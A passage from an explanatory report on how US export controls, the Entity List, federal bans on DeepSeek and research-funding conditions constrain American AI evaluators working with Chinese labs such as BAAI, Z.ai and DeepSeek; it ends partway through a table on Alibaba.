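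BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers a wider range of recipients, including the armed forces, the national police and bodies whose work is meant to support military equipment. But for China it applies only to items on a set list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* shows that in August 2026 the list included some computers and some information-security software, but not EAR99 items. An American team could therefore send EAR99 test code to an unlisted Chinese company that also supplies the army without breaking this rule. BIS publishes the names of some Chinese military end users, but exporters have to check other recipients themselves.

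BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the limits on support to cover military end users in general. That could have required a licence to advise a military supplier on public test software. As of August 2026, the regulation still did not include the change.

BIS applied the existing limits to AI in May 2025, on the same day the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models for companies headquartered in China if they know the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Trade Compliance Flash*, thought the policy might be broader than the controls on model weights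 that were being withdrawn. It was mainly concerned about data centres, since BIS might infer that they knew what their Chinese customers were doing.

Running a benchmark is not training as BIS describes it, because the test does not change the model. Fine-tuning a model for elicitation comes closer to training, as does giving a developer a detailed account of its model's failures if the developer will use it to train the next version. Neither needs a licence under this policy if the American side has no knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

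### Knowledge and penalties

An evaluator can't avoid these rules by declining to ask questions. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. If a Chinese laboratory's website describes a project for a military-intelligence unit, an American evaluator who agrees to help with that project could not credibly claim ignorance on the grounds that nobody had read the page. A general allegation in a congressional report is much weaker evidence, but it would be a good reason to investigate the partner's work and record the findings.

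Knowledge matters less when the licence requirement comes from the item itself. If controlled hacking software needs a licence for a particular recipient in China, sending it without one is a violation even if the sender mistakenly classified it as EAR99. BIS's enforcement rules also prohibit causing, aiding, permitting or approving a violation, so a manager who signs off on an illegal transfer can be liable too.

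Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving wilfulness, up to the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. It can also take away a violator's right to export.

A Chinese partner can be added to the Entity List without breaking any American rule. In its May 2025 statement, BIS warned that it may list foreign parties for acting against US national security interests, for example by training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

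## The Entity List and the Chinese AI bodies on it

Private test code that is EAR99 can go to most recipients in China without a licence, but sending it to a body on the Entity List requires one. The developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), two of the Chinese bodies that matter most for AI evaluation, are both on the list. DeepSeek was not on it in mid-2026, although a government committee had reportedly approved adding it.

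### How the government lists a foreign body

BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign bodies that might divert American goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that the grounds for listing later expanded to any activity against US national security or foreign policy interests. The list can include companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals, but not Americans.

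The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. According to the rule that listed Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025), the committee adds a body by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a body on the list.

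To list a body, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the body has been involved in activities against US interests, or that there is a significant risk it will be. This is a much lower standard than proof in court. BIS can list a body that hasn't broken an export rule or even handled American goods, and it doesn't have to warn the body or invite public comments first.

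A listed body can ask the committee to remove it. BIS reviews the request first, which can take more than 30 days. The committee then has 30 days from receiving the request to review it. The licence requirement stays in force until BIS publishes the removal.

The government sometimes removes organisations from the Entity List because its foreign policy has changed. In the rule that listed Zhipu, BIS also removed three Indian organisations, including two nuclear research centres. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) said this would make joint energy research easier. A US–China agreement on AI testing could in principle lead to BAAI's removal too, but every department on the committee would have to agree.

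### What a listing changes

Under section 744.16 of the EAR, each entry on the list has its own licence requirement and policy for reviewing applications. Some entries cover only certain items, but those for Zhipu and BAAI cover everything subject to the EAR. For both, BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse them. This is the most common review policy on the list.

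Even an applicant with a good case might wait a long time for a licence. Export licence applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

Licence exceptions are almost never available for listed bodies. Z.ai, for example, can't receive controlled hacking tools under the cybersecurity exception, even to help fix a flaw.

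The licence requirement applies when a listed body is the buyer, the end user, the final recipient or an intermediary. An American team therefore can't avoid the requirement by sending test code to an unlisted university that will pass it to BAAI. The university would also need a licence to give BAAI the code, because American software remains subject to the EAR after it reaches China.

BIS says an American company can have some dealings with a listed body, but it considers every such transaction a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks. BIS has no power over imports and does not prohibit Americans from buying things from a listed body. The table compares what an American evaluator can do with an unlisted Chinese laboratory and with a listed body such as BAAI or Z.ai. It assumes that the private material is EAR99 and that nobody intends a use BIS restricts, such as military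 intelligence.

| Activity | Unlisted laboratory | BAAI or Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing published research | No licence | No licence |
| Downloading and testing its open-weight models | No licence | No licence |
| Sending it a public benchmark such as ExploitBench | No licence | No licence |
| Sending it private test code | No licence | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Explaining an unpublished elicitation method | No licence | Licence needed if the method counts as technology |
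| Receiving its private test code | No licence | No licence |
| Sending back a corrected copy of that code | No licence | Licence needed, probably refused |

The EAR do not generally prohibit a bank transfer to a listed body, unless it finances or otherwise supports an illegal export. But the Treasury keeps its own sanctions list, which evaluators also need to check.

### Joint research, staff and hosted models

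BIS confirms that American companies can do research with listed universities. If the project is limited to fundamental research, its results are not subject to the EAR, so the listing does not affect them. The same reasoning should apply to BAAI, so an American university and BAAI could run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, compare their results and write a paper together.

The listing still limits what an American team can contribute to such a project. A team that wanted to add 50 unpublished hacking tasks would have to publish them first or run them without its Chinese partner.

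BIS treats the employees of a listed university as part of the university. Releasing source code or technology to someone who works for any listed body may require a licence, even inside the United States. If Li, the Chinese engineer at the American nonprofit, still worked part-time at BAAI, the nonprofit might need a licence to show Li its EAR99 source code, although it could show the code to any other Chinese colleague without one. If Li had left BAAI, the nonprofit could hire Li, but BIS would expect it to look into the connection first.

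BIS does not apply a university's Entity List entry to people who are only students there, because they do not have an employee's duties to the institution. It still treats enrolment at a listed university as a red flag, and the ordinary deemed-export rules apply.

If an evaluator tests a Z.ai model on the company's own servers, sending test items that include unpublished source code for a hacking task is an export to a listed body. The evaluator can avoid this by waiting for the weights to be released and running a separate copy.

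Reporting a security flaw could also require a licence. An American team that finds a flaw in software Z.ai maintains may want to tell the company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers find out. BIS's cyber controls do not cover a simple flaw report, but Z.ai's entry also applies to EAR99 technology, which could include unpublished instructions for repairing software. Publishing the report would remove the need for a licence but would also alert attackers.

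BAAI's membership of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions, complicates work with the whole group. An American institution that emailed private test code to all eight members, or uploaded it to a folder they share, would need a licence because of BAAI, even if the other seven could receive the code without one. An agreement with one unlisted member would be simpler, as long as the code did not reach BAAI.

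### Zhipu

BIS announced on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, that it was adding Zhipu and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Nine of the ten were connected with Zhipu, and the other was developing lithography technology, which is used to make chips.

BIS said it listed the ten because they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The published rule gave no further details, such as a military customer or a particular project. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. BIS did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge from the rule who was right, but American evaluators have to follow the listing either way.

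BIS named the companies one by one because an entry does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries. Seven of the ten have "Zhipu" in their names, including companies in Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The other three, Beijing Lingxin, Beijing Yuanyin and Nanjing Zhihu, are harder to recognise. Branch offices don't need separate entries because they are legally part of the listed company.

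Searching the Entity List for the developer's current name, Z.ai, may miss the company. The rule gives "Zhipu AI" as an alias of the main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, but does not mention Z.ai. The licence requirement applies to the company whatever it calls itself. Name changes are a familiar problem for BIS. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) describes Tenco, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS updated the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name.

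Addresses can help identify a listed body, but they can also create false alarms. Zhipu's main entry lists an office in Building 9 at No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing, and BAAI's lists one in Building 8 at the same street number. BIS treats sharing an address with a listed body as a red flag. An unlisted start-up in one of these buildings could still receive EAR99 code, but the American sender would first have to check that the start-up was a separate company and would not pass the code to its listed neighbours.

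Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, American evaluators can't easily give it their private tests, even if they want its help understanding a surprising result. The listing did not stop Zhipu from developing GLM-5.3 or CAISI from testing it.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Trump administration added BAAI to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, two months after taking office. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions that day, from China and several other countries.

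BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. It said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. As with Zhipu, the government did not publish the evidence.

Unlike Zhipu's entry, BAAI's has a footnote extending it to certain items made outside the United States that are subject to the EAR because of their links to American technology. A British or Singaporean partner might therefore need a BIS licence to lend BAAI computing hardware, even if no American took part.

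BAAI rejected the accusation, called itself a private non-profit research institution and urged the United States to withdraw the listing, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Concordia AI's newsletter, by contrast, classes BAAI as a state-backed laboratory. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) quotes BAAI's argument that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. The institute says it has released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that its models have had more than 600 million downloads.

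Evaluators can use the published models and datasets without a licence. This openness does not disprove the American accusation, because an institute can publish most of its work and still help the military with the rest.

BAAI also said that the listing would damage openness in AI research, and The Wire China reported that it was set to make international cooperation on AI risks harder. The listing probably does hinder joint technical work that depends on private test code. It affects conferences and safety dialogues much less, since participants can still discuss published research and general ideas. The listing does not forbid American scientists to attend BAAI's forums, and any who stay away usually do so out of caution or because of political pressure.

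### When institutions go further than the law requires

In May 2019, BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based professional society that publishes many leading computing journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers or handling them as editors, which was more than the rules required. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to its journals.

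The restriction was unnecessary because the Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the EAR, and peer review generally is not.

An American institution could easily make the same mistake with BAAI, for instance by barring its staff from reviewing a BAAI paper or speaking at a BAAI conference. BIS's advice may encourage this, since it describes any dealings with a listed body as a red flag. A lawyer who reads that warning without the rest of the rules might well advise against any contact.

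Joint evaluations do need more care than peer review, because evaluators often want to keep their best tests secret.

### DeepSeek and the unpublished listings

In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listings. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing were Chinese firms working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and BIS did not comment on DeepSeek.

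The article did not give the committee's reasons for approving DeepSeek, but it described several American complaints about the company. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips. Anthropic had accused the company of extracting capabilities from Claude models to improve DeepSeek's models.

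Reuters' sources said the administration was trying to avoid more tension with Beijing. They pointed in particular to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025. Citing Politico, Warren wrote in her letter that the Trump administration had blocked BIS from adding more than 100 companies. Neither Reuters nor Warren traced the decision to a specific White House order.

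The evidence that BIS stopped adding names is firmer. Koren and Spicher, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. By 26 June 2026 it had added none for eight months, the longest gap since 2008. Warren wrote on 29 July that BIS had added none since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. She asked the Commerce Department for an explanation by 12 August. BIS does not appear to have listed DeepSeek by early December 2026.

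The committee's approval has no effect on exporters until BIS publishes it, so an American evaluator could send DeepSeek private EAR99 test code without an Entity List licence. But the separate rule on Chinese military intelligence also applies to unlisted companies, and the State Department official's allegation would be a good reason to look into DeepSeek's work before sending anything.

The unpublished listings make a long project with DeepSeek risky, because BIS could publish them at any time. If an American laboratory sent DeepSeek a private test program in January and BIS listed the company in February, the January transfer would still be legal, but the laboratory would need a licence for each later correction or new version. When BIS listed Zhipu, the rule took effect on the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Shipments already in transit had about a month to arrive, but a similar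 grace period would be little help to a laboratory that emails its code, because email arrives almost immediately.

BIS still enforces the existing list, though it is adding entities more slowly. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations.

### Companies that listed bodies own

BIS has also tried to extend the list to companies that listed bodies own. Its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, applied an owner's restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed bodies together held at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Koren and Spicher put the number of companies this added in China alone at about 20,000.

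China retaliated, and the rule became part of US-China trade negotiations. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would extend its suspension of restrictions on sending dual-use goods to 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Chinese government said this carried out the results of the latest trade talks. BIS gave no reason for its extension, but the matching dates suggest the two decisions were linked.

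As of December 2026, a subsidiary of a listed body can receive EAR99 code without a licence if it is a separate company, is not itself listed and is not acting as a front for its owner. BIS encourages exporters to check that the code will not reach the listed body.

Suppose Z.ai owns 30% of a new joint evaluation company, BAAI owns 25% and an unlisted university owns the rest. Under the suspended rule, the two listed owners' shares would add up to 55%, so the company would face Entity List restrictions even though neither controlled it. Until the rule returns, an American partner can send the company private EAR99 code, as long as the company keeps it from Z.ai and BAAI. That would be difficult if their engineers worked on the tests.

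## Bans on Chinese AI in government systems, and government tests of it

Several bans restrict which Chinese AI American officials, and some of the people who work for them, can use. These bans are separate from the export rules, which restrict what Americans can send to China. The main federal bans name DeepSeek but not Zhipu, although Zhipu is the one on the Entity List.

None of these bans stops a private American institution from testing a Chinese model with its own money and machines. But to test some models, a government contractor, a state university or a federal evaluator such as CAISI may need an exemption or a computer that the ban does not cover.

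### DeepSeek's app and its weights

People can use a DeepSeek model through the company's app or website, which sends their prompts to servers in China. They can also use a copy hosted by an American cloud company, which then receives their prompts. Or they can download the weights and run the model themselves. If their machine has no network connection, the prompts and answers stay on it.

Running the weights on an isolated machine still leaves some risks. The downloaded files could contain malicious code, although isolation limits the damage. The model could also write insecure software, but this matters less in a test, where evaluators score the software rather than use it.

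The bans treat these uses differently:

| Ban | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights on an isolated government machine |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's order (February 2025) | Banned on state devices and networks | Probably banned |
| Defence ban (December 2025) | Banned on Defense Department systems | Banned without a waiver |
| Intelligence ban (December 2025) | Banned on national security systems | Unclear |
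| Homeland Security order (July 2026) | Banned on civilian agencies' systems | Probably banned without an exception |

### The first bans in 2025

DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, and American agencies soon began to restrict it. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) covers early action by the Navy, the Pentagon, NASA and the states of Texas, New York and Virginia. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices.

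Several bureaus of the Commerce Department, the parent department of NIST and CAISI, told their staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. Engadget's *Commerce Department divisions reportedly ban DeepSeek from government devices* quotes one bureau's email telling staff not to open "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". A cautious employee might treat DeepSeek's Hugging Face page as a related website, even though the model weights hosted there are not an application. CAISI still evaluated DeepSeek models later in 2025, so these instructions did not end testing within the department.

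Virginia's order, which Governor Glenn Youngkin issued on 11 February 2025, was broader. According to Inside Global Tech, it prohibited state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors from doing so on equipment the state owned or leased, and anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks.

State universities had to comply too. George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) notified staff that the ban applied immediately to all university-owned devices and university networks.

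Under this order, a computer scientist at George Mason who wanted to test DeepSeek V4-Pro probably could not use a university workstation, even if it were offline, because the order covered DeepSeek's AI and not just its app. A personal laptop on the campus network would probably be off limits too. The scientist could run the model on a personal computer at home, since the order did not cover private equipment on a private network.

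A cloud server that the university rents is a harder case. The state has not issued it as a device, but the university might regard it as university equipment, so the scientist would do well to ask before downloading the weights. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would not raise this problem, because Virginia's order was about DeepSeek's products.

An evaluator with permission to test a model may still need the agency's technical staff to remove a network block before downloading it. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that existing agency blocks and the need for research exceptions complicated efforts in Congress to ban DeepSeek across the government. Federal staff seldom tried to reach DeepSeek. The Department of Agriculture, for example, had recorded one attempt that year.

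### The defence and intelligence bans

In December 2025 Congress banned DeepSeek from military systems through the annual defence authorisation act. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the defence secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices.

The term includes any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also includes AI from organisations that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%. Because the definition depends on who developed the AI, the Pentagon can't avoid the ban by running the weights on an isolated computer.

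Defence contractors may not use covered AI to perform their contracts. If the Army pays a university to compare open-weight models, the university needs a waiver to include DeepSeek V4-Pro. Another laboratory at the same university could test the model with a private foundation's money, because that work is not part of the contract. The two laboratories would need to keep their work separate so that the DeepSeek results stayed out of what the university delivered to the Army.

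The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, expects the government to make contractors, subcontractors and lower-tier suppliers certify that they comply. A false certification could expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government.

The statute only required the secretary to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from other Chinese developers and from companies based in Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only where the secretary judged it a risk to national security. The ban on contractors' use of that AI depends on the same guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban more broadly, as extending to AI from the four countries, and Freshfields also reads it as covering any company based in them.

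Z.ai meets the statute's definition of a covered AI company on two grounds, because it is based in China and is on the Entity List. That status alone does not prohibit a defence contractor from running GLM-5.3. The contractor needs to check whether the secretary has issued guidance that covers the model, and whether its own contract has stricter terms.

The secretary can waive the ban case by case for reasons that include scientifically valid research and "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". A test of whether a DeepSeek model could help hackers break into military networks would easily qualify. The secretary must also take steps to reduce any risks the waiver creates, which could mean requiring the evaluators to use an isolated machine.

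The same act has a separate provision for the intelligence agencies. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* directs the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The provision covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which is narrower than the defence ban's "any artificial intelligence". An analyst who downloads the weights and runs them with American software is arguably not using a DeepSeek application or service. This distinction may not matter much for evaluators, because the standards must include exceptions for research and national security.

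### The Homeland Security order

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026. The public learned of it on 19 October, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day.

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council of officials to review suppliers that may threaten national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council makes recommendations, and DHS, the Defense Department or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence can then issue an order for the agencies it is responsible for. The first order, in 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agencies' purchases and systems, and was unrelated to China.

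Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the new order in detail. Civilian agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and either remove the ones they have or ask for an exception. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it also does not affect private businesses and individuals.

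DHS gave several reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide powers to get into private companies' systems.
- DeepSeek's hosted services collect personal information when people create accounts, and may track users and their devices.
- Officials or vendors who type sensitive information into its apps may send it to China, where it could become useful intelligence.
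- Outside security researchers found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app.
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities.

Only the last of these applies to weights on an isolated machine. The others come from DeepSeek's app or servers, which an evaluator who downloads the weights doesn't use. DHS described the last as a possibility, but cited specific research for the flaws in the iPhone app.

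At a press conference in Beijing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising technology and trade. Mao said China would protect its companies' rights and interests. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

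John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the order. In the committee's press release, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he promoted a bill that would extend the ban to AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries.

### Downloaded weights and products built on DeepSeek

DHS's reasons are mostly about the hosted service, but its order also covers DeepSeek's products in general and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If an American start-up fine-tunes DeepSeek V4-Pro to summarise legal documents, a civilian agency can't keep using the resulting product without an exception, even if it runs entirely on American servers.

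It would be odd if the order covered the start-up's version but not the original weights, so an agency that has downloaded the weights should assume that the order applies to them. The part about purchases matters little here because the weights are free. But the duty to remove DeepSeek products applies whether or not the agency paid for them, and an isolated test computer is still an agency system.

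The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could also cover test questions written by a DeepSeek model. Such questions contain no DeepSeek software and can't send anything to China, but a DeepSeek model was used to develop them. An agency that wanted to be safe could write its questions with another model. Agencies can keep Inspect, the British test package that can test many models, because it wasn't built on DeepSeek.

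Agencies can request an exception in writing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. The request needs a "compelling justification", such as a serious effect on critical work or the national interest, and should describe other ways to reduce the risk. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the order has no exception specifically for research or testing, unlike the defence ban. An evaluator could argue that the country needs to know what DeepSeek's models can do, and could offer to run them on an isolated machine as a safeguard.

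The deadline is another difficulty. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception, but Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count them. Counting from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, almost a month before the public knew about the order. Counting from publication in the Federal Register, it would end on 19 December. The earlier date is the more natural reading, because DHS addressed the order to agencies, not the public. Either way, DeepSeek will presumably release new models after the deadline, and an agency that wants to test one would need CISA to accept a late request.

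### Government contractors

An order under the 2018 law also affects government contractors. A standard contract clause prohibits them from supplying a banned product or using one to perform the contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, an article on the Acronis order by the law firm PilieroMazza. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, for new orders while the work is under way.

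The clause applies only if the order covers the contract. A security company that tests chatbots for the Department of Agriculture could not use a DeepSeek model to grade the answers, but it could run DeepSeek V4-Pro in a study it paid for itself and publish the results.

Work that supports several customers at once is harder to classify. If the company's engineers write all their test code with a coding assistant built on DeepSeek, some of that code will probably end up in the Department of Agriculture's project. According to a National Law Review article on the Acronis order, the government had not explained what counts as prohibited "use", or whether contractors must report every use they discover. The company could reduce the risk by keeping DeepSeek models only on machines it never uses for federal work.

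### What government evaluators can still test

CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so the DHS order applies to it. The order does not affect its work on most other Chinese models. CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026, after the order, and did not need an exception because the model is not a DeepSeek product. The presence of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List did not prevent the assessment either.

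CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and can keep citing that result, but it would probably need an exception to run the model again. Evaluators change their tests over time and have to rerun older models to keep scores comparable, so evaluating DeepSeek's models now takes more planning.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI compared it with other models on ExploitBench and gave each score a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how much the score could vary by chance. The benchmark is small, so Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 could partly be luck. If evaluators compared these scores with an old DeepSeek score from a slightly different set-up, they could easily mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

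CAISI could instead ask its British partner, UK AISI, to run DeepSeek's models. UK AISI has already tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and is not bound by an American order. If it ran the model in London and sent CAISI the scores, no DeepSeek product would enter an American system. CAISI would have less control over the test, and the two institutes would need to agree beforehand on the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

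An American university or nonprofit with no relevant government contract could do the same work inside the United States, though a state university would first have to check its own state's rules. CAISI could read the published results. It would be riskier for CAISI to pay for the test, because the institution would then be a federal contractor using DeepSeek in its work.

These tests are just as useful with the bans in place. DHS was mainly worried about where officials' data would go, while the Kimi K3 assessment measured how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. Removing DeepSeek from government computers protects the data on them, but a hacker can still download the weights and use them against the same agencies.

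The choice of model affects which rules would restrict a joint evaluation. CAISI could run GLM-5.3 freely but would need a licence to send its developer, Z.ai, private test code. With a DeepSeek model, CAISI could for now send the developer ordinary private code without an Entity List licence, but would probably need CISA's permission to run the model on its own computers. A privately funded nonprofit would face only the export rules in either case.

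## Conditions on federal funds, federal staff, contracts and personal data

An American university can do open research with BAAI without an export licence, even though the institute is on the Entity List. However, the university can't use a Pentagon grant to pay for that research. Funding conditions like this one often restrict work that the export rules allow. Separate rules apply to federal staff and to anyone who holds large amounts of sensitive data about Americans.

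### Disclosure and talent programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is one of the largest federal funders of university research. Its *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) requires institutions that apply for its grants to keep copies of their senior researchers' foreign contracts and appointments and provide them on request. Those researchers must also complete security training in the 12 months before they apply. These rules do not forbid a joint evaluation with a Chinese laboratory, but hiding one could cause serious trouble, and NSF reserves the right to use analytical tools to look for undisclosed ties.

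Universities that receive NSF money directly must also report support worth $50,000 or more a year from any one source associated with China or another "country of concern". NSF counts non-cash support, including travel, research data, equipment time and special access. If Moonshot AI gave a university early model access worth $30,000 and paid $25,000 for the university's researchers to visit Beijing in the same year, the university would have to report the $55,000 total. Downloading Kimi K3's public weights shouldn't count, because something free to everyone has no obvious dollar value.

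NSF does prohibit its senior researchers from taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, applies the same ban to its own grants. Both use a definition from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which has two parts. The sponsor must be a country of concern, an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on certain Pentagon lists. The programme must also offer the researcher something of value in exchange for doing at least one of several things, such as:

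- Handing over an American institution's intellectual property or unpublished data without permission.
- Recruiting other researchers into the programme.
- Accepting a contract that the researcher can leave only in extraordinary circumstances.
- Hiding the arrangement from an employer or a federal funder.

A trip to Shanghai to test a model could become malign if the researcher agreed to bring a university's private test items without permission. Payment by a Chinese laboratory does not by itself make the trip malign.

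Confidentiality agreements are a less obvious danger. A Chinese developer might give an American professor valuable early access to a model and ask the professor to keep the arrangement secret. If that secrecy extends to the university and NSF, the arrangement could meet the definition even if the professor never thought of it as a talent programme. The contract can avoid this by allowing disclosure to both.

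### The Pentagon's ban on funded collaboration

The Department of War goes further than NSF's current rules. Its 2026 guidance prohibits universities from using its funds for fundamental research with any organization on any of 13 government lists, or with its employees. One of the 13 is the Entity List, so the ban covers BAAI and Z.ai. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* notes that the 2025 version used only four lists. According to Michigan State University, the changes were to take effect within 60 days of the guidance's release on 9 March 2026.

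Congress imposed this ban for only one of the 13 lists. That list, named after section 1286 of a 2018 defence act, covers foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a threat to the research it funds. An assistant secretary can waive the statutory ban for an individual grant or contract if this serves national security. The Pentagon added the other lists as its own policy, so it could change that part of the ban without a new law.

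The export rules are most generous to fundamental research, but openness does not make a project with a listed body eligible for Pentagon money.

The department defines a prohibited collaboration as research with a listed body or its employees that an applicant includes in a grant proposal. A professor with a Pentagon grant could therefore use private money to write a paper with BAAI, as long as the two projects were separate.

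The paper could still cause problems when the department reviews a later proposal, because it looks at the applicant's co-authors from the past five years. If any of them are affiliated with a listed body at the time of the review, the department requires measures to reduce the risk, which it chooses case by case. It says co-authorship alone should not lead to rejection. But a professor who publishes with DeepSeek today could face such measures in 2029 if BIS has added DeepSeek to the Entity List by then.

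Pentagon-funded projects also can't use equipment from a listed body, which clearly rules out borrowing BAAI's servers. The guidance doesn't define equipment, so it is less clear whether the ban covers running GLM-5.3 on the university's own machines. Model weights are not equipment in the ordinary sense, and downloading them involves no collaboration with Z.ai, but a cautious university would still ask the Pentagon before using the model.

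### The list of Chinese military companies

Another of the 13 lists names "Chinese military companies". Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and Baidu, which develops the Ernie models. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the list grew from 134 entities to 188. Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the Pentagon's description of them.

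The list is not an export ban. *NSF's Ban on Chinese Entities Seriously Harms China–US Scientific Cooperation* (Hu, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes it as keeping companies out of the American military's supply chain, with no effect on research unrelated to the Pentagon. The commentary argues against American restrictions, but UCSF also tells its researchers that the government's lists rest on different laws and have different effects. Funders use the lists for purposes those laws don't require.

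The consequences therefore depend on who is working with Alibaba:

| American evaluator | Effect of Alibaba's place on the list |
|---|---|
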